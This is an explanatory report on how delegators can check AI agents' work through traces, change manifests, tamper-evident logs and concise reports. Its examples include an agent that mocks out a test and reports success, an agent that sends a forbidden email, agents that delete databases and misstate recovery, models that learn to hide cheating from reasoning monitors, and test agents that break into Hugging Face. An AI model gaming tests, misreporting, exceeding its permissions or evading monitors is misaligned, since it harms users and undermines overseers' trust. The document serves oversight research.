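| 4 Agent step: test the fix | The changed login code | "All tests pass." | 45 s | $0.05 |
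| 4.1 Model call | The conversation so far | "I'll test against a copy of the database", with a request to run the tests | 4 s | $0.02 |
| 4.2 Tool call: terminal | The test command | Error: could not connect to the database | 30 s | $0 |
| 4.3 Model call | The conversation and the error | "I'll use a mock instead", with requests to edit the test and run it again | 5 s | $0.02 |
| 4.4 Tool call: file editor | New lines that replace the database with a mock | File saved | 1 s | $0 |
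| 4.5 Tool call: terminal | The test command | 48 passed | 3 s | $0 |
| 4.6 Model call | The conversation and the test output | "All tests pass." | 2 s | $0.01 |

The only error message is in span 4.2, but the delegator most needs to see span 4.4, an edit that succeeded. After that edit, the login test no longer used a real database, so passing the test doesn't show that Anna can log in.

Developers usually produce spans by adding code around the functions that call the model and the tools. Other systems intercept the traffic between the agent and its tools, which requires no access to the agent's software. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that some logs keep the full inputs and results, while others keep only details such as timestamps, cost or status. The second kind would show that the agent edited a file in span 4.4, but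 not that it added a mock.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for naming details of generative AI activity, such as which model ran and how many tokens (pieces of text) it processed. These shared names let one program display traces from many agents. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, point out that traces following the conventions record what happened but don't assess whether it was correct. The way a developer sets up the recording also affects how a run is divided into spans, so one agent's web search might appear as a single span and another's as ten.

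### Who the viewers are for

The programs LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix display traces, typically as a tree of spans with the time and cost of each. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, includes a viewer for its test logs. Docent uses language models to summarise, group and search transcripts for human reviewers, according to *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026).

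Searching and grouping mainly help people who build agents and have thousands of runs to look through. Manglik and colleagues describe the usual practice as reading a few failed runs and guessing at a cause. Their system tests each guess against the whole collection. In one example, agents working on expert-level exam questions gave 112 wrong answers that used Python code, and 94 of these (84%) came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. In 19 runs the agent cross-checked its work and still missed the mistake. A developer who read only three of these runs might not have recognised the pattern.

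Few tools are built for a delegator who has one run and wants to know whether to accept the result. AgentGUI, another viewer, was built for researchers and developers who run many agents at once. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) also note that studying traces uses up some of the time that delegating was meant to save.

HANSEL, which rebuilds the pages behind a web agent's answer, is one exception. Another is FeedbackTrace, a test from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) that uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. A program reads the trace up to, but not including, the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have checked. In one example, an agent deleted saved data while cleaning up a session, though the user might have wanted to keep it. A program that reliably identified such decisions could spare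 the delegator from reading most of the trace.

### Replaying a run and running it again

Replaying a record means displaying its stored steps in order. Nothing runs, so the steps and results are the same every time. Re-executing a run means starting the agent again, from the beginning or a chosen step, so the model writes new text and the tools act again.

VibeTrace, a viewer for the coding agent OpenCode, lets users restart a run from any earlier step. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked for a web page that suggests meals and disliked the visual style, which the agent had chosen without consulting him. He restarted the run from just before the agent began building, keeping their earlier discussion of the features, and told the agent to settle the design first. This time the agent asked him about the style. VibeTrace showed the old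 and new runs side by side.

An agent may produce a different result when rerun with the same instructions. Yan and colleagues ran an agent without any added instructions five times on the same 20 coding tasks. The average pass rate was 65%, and the published spread implies that the agent solved 12 tasks in one round, 13 in three rounds and 14 in one. Results on individual tasks may have varied more than these totals, since the agent could have solved different tasks each round.

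Suppose the shop's developer re-executes the login run from span 4.3, and this time the agent starts the database and tests the fix properly. If the agent also rewrites the fix, the new test result doesn't apply to the code in the pull request. A successful re-execution doesn't show why the first run failed either. If the developer adds an instruction and the agent then succeeds, it might have succeeded without the instruction too, so the developer would need to compare several attempts with it and several without. Re-execution can also repeat side effects, such as sending customers the same email twice.

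### How well people find errors

Yan and colleagues tested whether traces are easier to understand in VibeTrace, which draws each action as a symbol, larger if the action took longer, and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a trace from a real coding session. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each person saw five of the traces in VibeTrace and five in OpenCode's ordinary terminal log.

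| | Terminal log | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gain with AgentGUI in a study of eight people. Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, taking 90 seconds each, and 80% with an existing viewer, taking 145 seconds each. One participant scored only 50% with the existing viewer, which accounts for some of the gap in accuracy.

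Both experiments measured how well people answer a question about a trace, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong. The questions told participants what to look for, and Zhao and colleagues also told them where in the display to find it, but a delegator gets neither hint. In both studies, the researchers tested a tool they had built.

Red marks also help only with failures that a tool reported. On the login task, they would draw the developer's attention to the failed connection in span 4.2, but the mock in span 4.4 would look normal. Not every red mark matters, either. One VibeTrace user, who had asked an agent to compare two ways of building an interface and present the comparison as a web page, saw three failures. The first, a limit on a search tool, did no harm because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent had no permission to write files, which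 is why he never got his web page.

People did worse in the studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where they had to find errors unaided. Summarising groups of steps made the traces shorter but could hide mistakes in individual steps. Attention can also fade over a long task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study in which four software engineers became less engaged and overlooked details of the assistant's output.

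### How well models find errors

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether a model could read long traces in place of people. For this test, four people with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled 841 errors in 148 traces, most of them from web research tasks and the rest from coding tasks. The first reading took about 30 minutes for a research trace and 40 for a coding trace, and four rounds of verification brought the total to nearly two hours per trace. Few delegators would spend that long on one run, and the time did not include checking facts outside the trace.

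Each model tested receives a trace and has to identify which spans contain errors and the type of each error. In May 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the span and the type of 18% of the errors in research traces and 5% in coding traces. Length was part of the problem, because the average coding trace had more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process the coding traces at all.

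The latest results come from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), which tested three methods with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's own method, Sauron, groups types of error that are likely to share evidence, investigates each group together and retrieves only the relevant parts of the trace. A separate check compares each claim with the step it cites before Sauron can use it.

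| Share of labelled errors found | Research: right span | Research: right span and type | Coding: right span | Coding: right span and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's judge, which reads the whole trace once | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Gandalf, an earlier system | 53% | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

A delegator mainly needs to know which span contains the error, because they can open it and work out what kind of error it is. But the best method still missed more than half of the errors in coding traces. The scores also don't show how many sound steps each method flagged by mistake. Sauron cost about $5.70 per trace, twice as much as TRAIL's judge.

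Madvil and colleagues report much higher scores for matching both span and type, 62% on research traces and 64% on coding traces. They used GPT-5.4, which scored only 15% and 1% when it read each trace in one go. But their score is the share of a method's flags that were right, while Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of labelled errors that a method found. A method that flags few errors could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells software for evaluating AI systems.

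One method judges each span separately and then looks for patterns across the run. In one trace, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video but invented them. Checking the spans one by one exposed a badly formed tool call and the invented figures, but missed the agent's poor search and repeated futile attempts, which were visible only across the whole run. A person who opens a single span would miss these problems too.

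Giving a model only an outline of the run does not seem to work for finding errors. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, received the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces. It came within two steps of the error in 18% of them and never identified the exact step. Always guessing the middle step was right 10% of the time on research traces.

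TRAIL's errors differ from those that would worry a delegator most. About 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow an instruction, and many of these had little effect. The agents ran on early 2025 models, and the researchers added constraints to the coding agent's instructions to provoke mistakes. Since 144 of the 148 traces contain errors, the test can't show whether a model would recognise a run without errors. Traverse, a newer test from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), includes correct runs, and models must find the first mistake in the others.

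### Errors that the trace alone can't show

Readers can find some errors only by comparing the trace with the result. Sanayei and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that told its user, "Done—report updated." The saved report put Amazon spending at $1,147, but the trace included the account data the agent had retrieved, which gave $1,832.48.

The researchers also built 637 pairs of assistant runs. In each pair, one run was clean and the other had a planted fault. Sauron, which can inspect both the trace and the files and data the agent left behind, flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. In one group of faults, the agent's action appeared in the trace but changed nothing. A judge that saw the complete trace but not the final data flagged the clean runs in this group more often than the faulty ones. A judge that saw only changes in the data separated the clean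 and faulty runs in this group perfectly, but did little better than chance across all the faults. The faults were artificial, and the same team built Sauron and the test.

### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence than tool results

A trace also contains text that the model wrote between tool calls, which often reads like an explanation of the run. The model generates this text the same way it generates its closing report, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the agent does next. Tool results come from the programs that ran, and the harness stores them even when they contradict the agent's account.

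In one trace in TRAIL, an agent wrote that it would pass a detailed task to a search agent, but its code only printed the task. A delegator who read the explanation would believe the search had taken place. In another trace, the agent wrote that some data didn't have the form it expected, without having looked at it.

Tool results show what a program returned, but not whether the agent ran the right program. In the exam questions that Manglik and colleagues describe, the results were real output from the wrong calculation, so a reader has to look at the code as well as the output to catch the error. The agent can also filter the output before the harness stores it, as happened with the formatting check that kept only the lines containing "Checked".

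Written reasoning can still show a developer where to look, as when the agent writes "I'll use a mock instead" in span 4.3. An agent would rarely write that unless it intended to use a mock, so the statement is fairly strong evidence of intent. If the trace contains no such statement, that is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't intend to use one, because a model can consider something without writing it down, as Mythos Preview occasionally did in Anthropic's tests.

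Training can make a lack of incriminating reasoning even less informative. Sanayei and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues showing that models can learn to hide evidence of cheating if training penalises them for what a monitor finds in their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Whatever the cause, this also makes reading the reasoning a weaker check. With such a model, the developer might find no mention of a mock in span 4.3, but the edit would still be in span 4.4.

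## How can a delegator learn everything an agent changed?

A trace records an agent's work in order, but a delegator who has to accept the work or clean up after it needs a list of what changed. One command in a trace may alter hundreds of records, while fifty others only read files.

Some of the changes will be side effects, which can be as minor as a leftover test customer in the shop's database. They can also be serious. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose unintended changes to the system left the machine unusable. A manifest lists the intended changes and the side effects together, with five details about each:

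- the object that changed, such as a cell, a file or an email
- its state before the run
- its state afterwards
- whether anyone has confirmed the change
- whether someone can undo it, and how

### A membership list and 31 reminders

Suppose the secretary of a rowing club asks an agent to put the renewal dates in the membership spreadsheet into one format and to draft a reminder email to every member whose membership has expired. The secretary adds that the agent must not send anything. It is 20 March 2026. The agent replies, "I standardised 96 renewal dates and prepared 31 reminders. The list still has 214 members." The secretary opens the spreadsheet and finds 214 rows with tidy dates, then opens the drafts folder and finds 31 reminders. Everything matches the report, but a manifest would look like this:

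| Object | Before | After | Confirmed? | Can the secretary undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal dates of 95 members | Mixed formats, such as "3 April 2026" | One format, such as "2026-04-03" | Yes, in the saved file | Yes, from a copy of the old file |
| Renewal date of member M004 | "03/04/2026" | "2026-03-04" | Yes, but the agent guessed which number was the month | Yes, from the copy |
| Row for M118 | Present | Missing | Yes | Yes, from the copy |
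| Row for M057 | One row | Two identical rows | Yes | Yes, by deleting one |
| Balance column | 214 formulas | 214 fixed numbers | Yes | Yes, from the copy |
| Drafts folder | No reminders | 31 reminders to 30 members | Yes, in the mailbox | Yes, by deleting them |
| Reminder to M004 | Did not exist | Sent | Yes, in the sent folder, but delivery is unknown | No |

The row count stayed at 214 because two errors cancelled out. The agent deleted M118, mistaking it for a duplicate of another member with the same name. Its script also stopped partway and copied M057 again when it restarted. Comparing the member numbers before and after exposes both errors. The news site Libnanews describes a similar test with an association's table of contributions, and it also gives more weight to a comparison of identifiers than to an agent's statement that it deleted no rows.

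The altered formulas are harder to spot. Each balance used to be calculated as the fee minus the member's payments, and the agent replaced that formula with its current result. The column looks the same and its total is still right, but when the treasurer enters the next payment, the balance won't change. To find this error, the secretary has to compare the formulas in the cells, not just the displayed numbers.

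The agent also made two mistakes that are hard to see from the 31 drafts. When the mail service didn't respond to its request to create a draft for M103, the agent repeated the request and created two. It had also sent the first reminder, to M004, to see how the message looked. If M004's renewal date meant 3 April, the club has told a member that a valid membership has expired. The secretary can apologise but can't take the message back.

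### When is a change confirmed?

An agent's request to change something doesn't prove that the change took place. In the Copilot sessions, 1.1% of requested file changes never took effect. A change can also take place without the agent receiving confirmation. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, describes a fault in which the response gets lost after the application has made the change. An agent that assumes the request failed and tries again can then create a duplicate, as happened with M103.

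A manifest should mark a change as confirmed only if something read the changed object back from the application after the write. If a run stops halfway, the manifest may have to list a change as "unknown" until someone checks. A mailbox can confirm that an email is still a draft or has been sent. However, as Libnanews points out, a message in the sent folder may still bounce later, and the folder doesn't show whether the recipient has read it.

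### Three ways to build a manifest

The agent can list its own changes, the harness can log every write operation, or the system can take a snapshot (a copy of the data at one moment) before and after the run and compare the two.

| Method | What it captures well | What it would miss or misstate for the rowing club |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lists its changes | Reasons, such as why it deleted M118 | Anything it overlooked or left out, such as the formulas |
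| The harness logs write operations | The order and time of each request | The effects of a script, which may appear as one command |
| The system compares snapshots | The net difference, whatever caused it | Who made each change, and anything outside the snapshot |

The first method, relying on the agent's own report, takes the least effort, but it fails when the agent doesn't finish. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran 9,468 trials in which six small open-weight models were given tasks with hidden hazards on nine kinds of database. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable account of the damage, usually because the agent ran out of turns before it could report. At least 4% of the reports that agents wrote missed or denied the change. Both figures are lower bounds because the scoring program also accepted some misleading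 reports. Larger models may do better, though they could also run out of turns on a longer task.

An agent may change something and still report that it refused the task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage agents cause, labels this outcome "refused but mutated" and has separate labels for runs that stalled or hit an error after an unauthorised change.

A log of write operations does not depend on the agent's memory, but it records commands and may not show their effects. If the club's agent ran a script to clean the spreadsheet, the log may contain one line for the script and nothing about M118. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, 23 of the 57 runs that lost data on a database called Valkey involved a command that empties a whole database. The agents meant to delete test data, but the live data was in the database that every connection opens by default. The log would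 show one short command and no list of the records it deleted.

The harness also has to recognise which operations change data. The researchers' measure of attempted damage missed updates in two kinds of database. By that measure, damage varied 4.1 times as much between databases as between models, but the ratio fell to between 2.5 and 2.9 after they included the missing updates. Some logs also omit important details. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft standard for agent authorisation requires audit logs to record the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. Such a log could show that the club's agent sent a message but not that it went to M004.

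Comparing snapshots avoids both problems, since it finds M118's missing row whether a script, a typed command or a bug removed it. But it doesn't show who made each change, so if the treasurer edits the spreadsheet during the run, those edits appear beside the agent's. It also misses any change that the agent makes and then reverses, and it doesn't show whether the agent copied the members' addresses to another website.

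A snapshot can also be incomplete without any visible sign. The software that *No Task Fails Every Time* used to read databases returned only the first 100 rows unless a query set its own limit. A 100-row snapshot of the club's spreadsheet would leave out 114 members. The researchers had to set a large limit and check that each table fell below it. They also had to copy the final state before the test software deleted the database.

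The methods work best together. Snapshots show what changed, the log helps separate the agent's changes from the treasurer's, and the agent can explain its reasons. If the snapshots show a change that the agent's list leaves out, the secretary knows to check that change first.

### Can someone undo the change?

An agent's word is also poor evidence of whether a change can be undone. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr reported that an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, had deleted his production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. According to Kaya and colleagues, the platform's rollback then restored the data.

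Recovery depends largely on what the application saves by default. In the trials, Apache Cassandra permanently lost none of the protected records in 432 runs, because it takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table. MySQL and SQLite lost some in 15% of runs. That figure somewhat overstates the harm, since in more than half of the runs with losses across all databases, the agents had deleted only a backup copy of the orders. MySQL might also have recovered more if the researchers had not cleared its change log before each trial. Recovery is also easier soon after a mistake, and the researchers tested Cassandra's recovery within seconds.

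Restoring a backup may not undo every change. Kaya and colleagues also ran scripted mistakes without an agent. The minimum backups that vendors recommend recovered all the lost protected records, but on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created survived the restoration. A delegator working from a manifest that listed only the lost records would leave that account in place.

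Restoring can also remove too much. If the secretary goes back to the old spreadsheet a day later, the club loses whatever the treasurer has entered since. Libnanews suggests recovering the old version as a separate copy and restoring only the affected cells. A related requirement of *Planarian* (2026), a system that saves and restores an agent's working state, is that local data, remote data and the agent's own context stay consistent. If the secretary corrects only M004's date, the member has still received a reminder based on the wrong date. If the agent then resumes with its old notes, it may apply that date again.

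### Listing changes before making them

Some tools can list their changes in advance through a dry run, which simulates an action without doing it (Fortune, 2026). Terraform, a program that sets up servers and databases from a written description, can print a plan of everything it would create, change or destroy. It works this out by comparing the description with its state file, a record of what it has set up before.

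For the rowing club, a plan might have listed "delete 1 row, replace 214 formulas, send 1 email, create 30 drafts". The secretary could have read it and stopped the run before the reminder to M004 went out. After the run, any entry in the manifest that was not in the plan, such as the second copy of M057, is an unplanned change.

A plan is only as accurate as the information behind it. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran Terraform's destroy command with an outdated state file and deleted the production database along with its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later because Amazon's support staff held another snapshot internally. A plan based on that file could also have been wrong about what existed. Conditions can also change between the plan and the run, for example if the treasurer adds a member.

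Many tools have no dry-run mode, and if the agent writes one into its own script, the same misunderstanding may affect both the preview and the real run. The secretary can instead have the agent run the real script on a copy of the spreadsheet, then compare the copy with the original. This shows the script's actual changes without risking the membership list. It works less well for emails, because the club can't test a reminder without either sending it or replacing the mail service with a stand-in.

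### Tests that grade the final state

Developers already compare snapshots when they test agents. *ClawsBench* (2026) has agents work in simulated services for email, calendars, documents and files, and compares the services' databases before and after each run to check, for example, that emails went to the right recipients and files to the right folders, regardless of the steps the agent took. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business tasks such as handling returned goods, compares the final database in each of its 507 cases with a golden state, the database as it should be after correct work. This also exposes side effects such as duplicate records or changes to unrelated objects. In 30 cases, the database alone can't show whether the agent succeeded, so the test also checks a required property of the agent's final response.

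The comparison fails if it examines the wrong state. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a test whose scoring program resets the database, performs the correct solution to find the expected result, and never restores the agent's version. The test's own software was unaffected because it used the score immediately. But the researchers' harness read the database again after the session and found the correct solution in place of the agent's work. In a demonstration, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check.

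The secretary has no golden state, since producing one would mean doing the work by hand. But the secretary can write down conditions before the run:

- every member number appears exactly once, as before
- only the date column differs
- each expired member has one draft
- the sent folder contains nothing new

These would have caught everything in the manifest except M004's ambiguous date, which is in the right column and the right format. Only someone who knows when M004 joined can resolve the ambiguity.

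### How a hash chain protects the log

A delegator may also need to know whether anyone has altered the record since the run. This matters most when whoever keeps the log could be harmed by what it shows, such as a company whose agent has mishandled a customer's data.

The usual protection relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, while any change gives a different one, and finding other data with a matching hash is not feasible in practice. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which actions agents may take, joins the hashes of its log entries into a chain with a standard function called SHA-256:

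H₀ = a fixed starting value

Hₙ = SHA-256(Hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n)

Each entry's hash covers the previous hash, which covers the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log. Here is a short log from the rowing club, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Original log | Hash | Log without the sent email | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the spreadsheet | 4f1a | Save the spreadsheet | 4f1a |
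| 2 | Send a reminder to M004 | 9c27 | Draft a reminder to M007 | d35e |
| 3 | Draft a reminder to M007 | 61b8 | Draft a reminder to M011 | 08fc |
| 4 | Draft a reminder to M011 | e092 | (none) | |

Suppose someone changes "Send" to "Draft" in entry 2 of the original log. A checking program recomputes the hash from 4f1a, the number 2 and the new words, and gets 7b30. The log still has 9c27, so the check fails. If the person replaces 9c27 with 7b30, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 now fails because its stored hash, 61b8, was computed using 9c27. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry.

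But someone who changes the log can also recompute all the later hashes, which is called resealing. In the right-hand log, someone has deleted the sent email, renumbered the remaining entries and resealed the chain from entry 2 onwards. Every hash is correct for its entry, so the check passes. Resealing would also hide the edit from "Send" to "Draft". Anyone can reseal a log because the hash formula is public and uses no secret, and a program could reseal thousands of entries in a moment. Signing the entries doesn't prevent this if the person changing the log also holds the signing key.

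### What an outside witness adds

The defence is to keep a record of the chain outside the operator's control. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool for agents, describes a witness that does this by regularly storing the number of entries and the latest hash. For the original log, the witness would hold "4 entries, e092". The resealed log has three entries, and its latest hash is 08fc. Adding a harmless fourth entry would bring the count back to 4, but the latest hash would still differ from e092.

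The witness never needs to see the entries, so the club would not have to share its members' details. But a witness can only vouch for entries that existed when it last stored the numbers. If it stores them at midnight, the operator can delete that afternoon's entries before then. The witness must also be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that a log an organisation controls may show tampering but still requires readers to trust the organisation.

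A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing one to the customer and the other to the auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, guards against this by requiring several independent witnesses to sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

Privacy can conflict with a permanent record. *aiAuthZ* hashes a digest of the sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the operator can later erase a member's address without breaking the chain. Halo-record never stores an action's raw arguments, only hashes and a redacted summary. The secretary can use such a log to confirm that M004's old renewal date was "03/04/2026" by checking it against a saved copy of the spreadsheet, but can't recover the date from the log alone, so a club that wants to undo changes also has to store the old values.

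### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects an entry only once it is in the log. If the harness never recorded the email to M004, the chain will still verify even though the email is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, states that it does not aim for completeness and that its guarantees cover only the events it receives.

One partial solution is to record an agent's actions at points it has to pass through. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, places observers at five such points, including every model call, tool call and memory write. Each observer numbers its own entries, so removing entry 17 leaves a visible gap between 16 and 18. This works only for the channels that the observers cover, so an agent that found another way to send email would leave no gap.

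Comparing the log with another system's record can reveal such an omission. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to external emails with attachments sent in March 2026. Each must have a permission that names its recipient and attachment and that a person approved beforehand. Three systems keep separate records: the agent logs what it sent, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

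The agent's log, the server's log and the gateway's log agree on one email. For a second, the agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, and the gateway delivered the message, but the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. For a third, the agent's log lacks the identifier linking it to the other records, and the server's log for that hour is missing, so Zhao calls the result undecidable. To support its claim, the firm has to match every email in the gateway's log, because a single exception disproves it.

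The rowing club's mail provider already serves as the gateway. The secretary can find the missing reminder to M004 by comparing the agent's log with the sent folder, even if neither the agent nor the harness recorded it.

### Hardware that vouches for the software

Even a complete log doesn't show whether the approved software produced it. With hardware attestation, a processor computes a hash of the software in a protected part of its memory and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the hash with the approved version's hash.

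In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit body that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would oversee TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open format for attested records of agent runs. The security company OPAQUE contributed it, after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The developers' page for TRACE gives a sample record that brings together these items:

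- the model, with a hash of its weights (the numbers it learned in training)
- the type of processor and its measurement of the software
- a hash of the policy in force, and whether the system enforced it
- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the tool-call transcript, and the number of calls
- an address in a public registry that only accepts additions

The sample run made three tool calls. A reader with the transcript can confirm that nobody has altered it, but a reader with only the record can't tell whether those calls drafted or sent emails. The hardware's evidence covers only what runs inside the protected memory. It can show that the club's agent ran under a drafts-only policy, but not what is in the mailbox, which is stored on the mail provider's computers.

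TRACE's developers call version 0.1 a preview and warn that changes may break existing software. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that doesn't show how many agents use it. Its announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed this from their statements. Other formats are also in development. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for the messages and session details of an agent's run.

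### Rebuilding a run from partial logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no manifest, so it had to work out from logs what the agents had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, identified the passwords and keys involved, and separated real effects from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI services had blocked the work because the log contained attack material, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

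Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 9 to 13 July. The company had retrieved only some of the agents' logs, so the agents may have taken more actions than the timeline includes. It matched the retrieved logs with those of its own platform, which gave it a second source for the actions that reached Hugging Face, but it had no second source for what the agents did elsewhere.

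Help Net Security calculates that someone reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read all the actions. Losey reports in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that OpenAI's own investigation involved more than seven billion logs. At that scale, investigators need software to read the logs, and its mistakes can end up in the timeline.

Outside investigators also need access to the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their account is independent of OpenAI's, but they presumably relied on the company's records.

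### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will soon have a legal duty to make such records possible. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao gives the current dates on which these duties begin:

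| Date | High-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices |

An agent that tidies a rowing club's membership list would almost certainly fall outside both groups. Article 12 requires systems within them to be able to keep logs, but as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. An employer whose agent emails rejections to job applicants could log every message and still be unable to show that a person approved each one. To prove that, the employer would have to decide before the first rejection which system records the approvals, and make sure the agent can't write to it.

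## How much should an agent report after a long run?

A complete log can settle a dispute months later, but few delegators can read one before deciding whether to accept the work. Reading the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes would take about 293 hours at one action a minute, or more than seven working weeks. A report short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of those actions, and the reader can't tell from the report what is missing.

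Ordinary runs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Across 5,115 real coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the median session had 59 actions and the median closing report made four claims. On average, reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. Reports were almost as thin when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later changed or removed some of it, so a thin report is not a warning sign.

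An agent can leave most steps out of its report without harm, but choosing which to keep is difficult. In the web runs that HANSEL's developers labelled, a reader needed only 25% of the steps to check the answer.

### What short reports leave out

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports alone. The researchers gave an agent 37 problems from SWE-bench Verified and four instructions for each: investigate, write a fix, run the tests and report, then assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model wrote questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what the agent had assumed. Another copy of the model then answered the same 4,799 questions using different records.

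| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When the researchers asked the agent the questions directly, it scored 93.6%. Anyone who asked the right question could therefore get the missing information, but a delegator seldom knows what to ask. In one run, the agent found that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain custom settings, but its reports did not explain this condition. In the 30 runs where hidden tests confirmed the fix, a gap of 34.8 points remained at the end.

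The readers were language models, so the scores don't show what people would notice. Some questions were about details that few delegators need, such as the names of test scripts. But the gap was still about 36 points on the questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervising the work.

### A rule for the first page

The first page is the part of a report that the delegator reads even when they skip the rest. A simple rule for filling it compares what reading an item might save with what reading it costs:

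Include the item if: chance it is wrong × loss if it is wrong × chance the reader catches it > cost of reading it

Suppose that, on a longer run for the online shop, the agent also carries out a database migration (a scripted change to a database's structure or contents) that nobody asked for. The migration merges customer accounts that share an email address. The agent also renames a variable, a label in the code that customers never see. The numbers below are invented, and the developer's time costs $1 a minute.

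| | Unrequested migration | Renamed variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is wrong | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Loss if it is wrong | $5,000 | $20 |
| Chance the reader catches it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected saving | $400 | $0.10 |
| Cost of reading | $4 | $0.50 |
| Belongs on the first page? | Yes | No |

Reading about the migration saves the developer about a hundred times as much time as it takes. The report can omit the renamed variable, which is already in the diff, because even 30 seconds spent reading about it would be wasted.

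An item's wording affects the chance that the reader catches an error. "Ran a database migration" gives the developer little to judge. "Merged 340 pairs of accounts that share an email address, on the live database" might remind the developer that couples often share an address. If the vaguer wording cut the chance of catching the error from 0.8 to 0.05, the expected saving would fall from $400 to $25.

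Xu and colleagues found something similar when two people examined a sample of the missing information. They estimated that agents had mentioned 55% to 59% of it, but without enough detail to answer the question. Adding only a mention of such items to the reports did not improve the reader's score, but adding evidence raised it by 19 points. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, so the gain would probably be smaller if an agent wrote its own report.

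The rule also treats each item separately, but if thirty items pass, the reader will get tired and catch fewer errors in all of them. The report should therefore start with the items that have the largest expected saving per minute.

### When the agent supplies the numbers

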